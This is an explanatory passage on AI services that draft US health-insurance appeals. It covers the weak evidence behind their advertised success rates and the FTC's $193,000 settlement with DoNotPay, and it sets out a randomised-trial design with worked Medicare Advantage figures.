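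**AI tools that draft appeals.** Several US services now use AI to write appeals against health insurers. They could help people who write poorly in English or can't afford a lawyer, but there is little independent evidence of how well they work. Claimable, one of them, has advertised a success rate of about 80%. That figure has no comparison group, so it could reflect which cases the company accepts more than how well its software writes. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had to pay $193,000 after the FTC accused it of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

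A good trial would offer the tool to a random half of the people who had been refused and compare how many in each half eventually got what they needed. The success rate of appeals alone would be misleading. If the tool doubled the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal, insurers would have to review about 940,000 cases a year instead of 472,000. If patients won half of the additional appeals, the overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 65%, but roughly 236,000 more people would get at least part of the care they had asked for.
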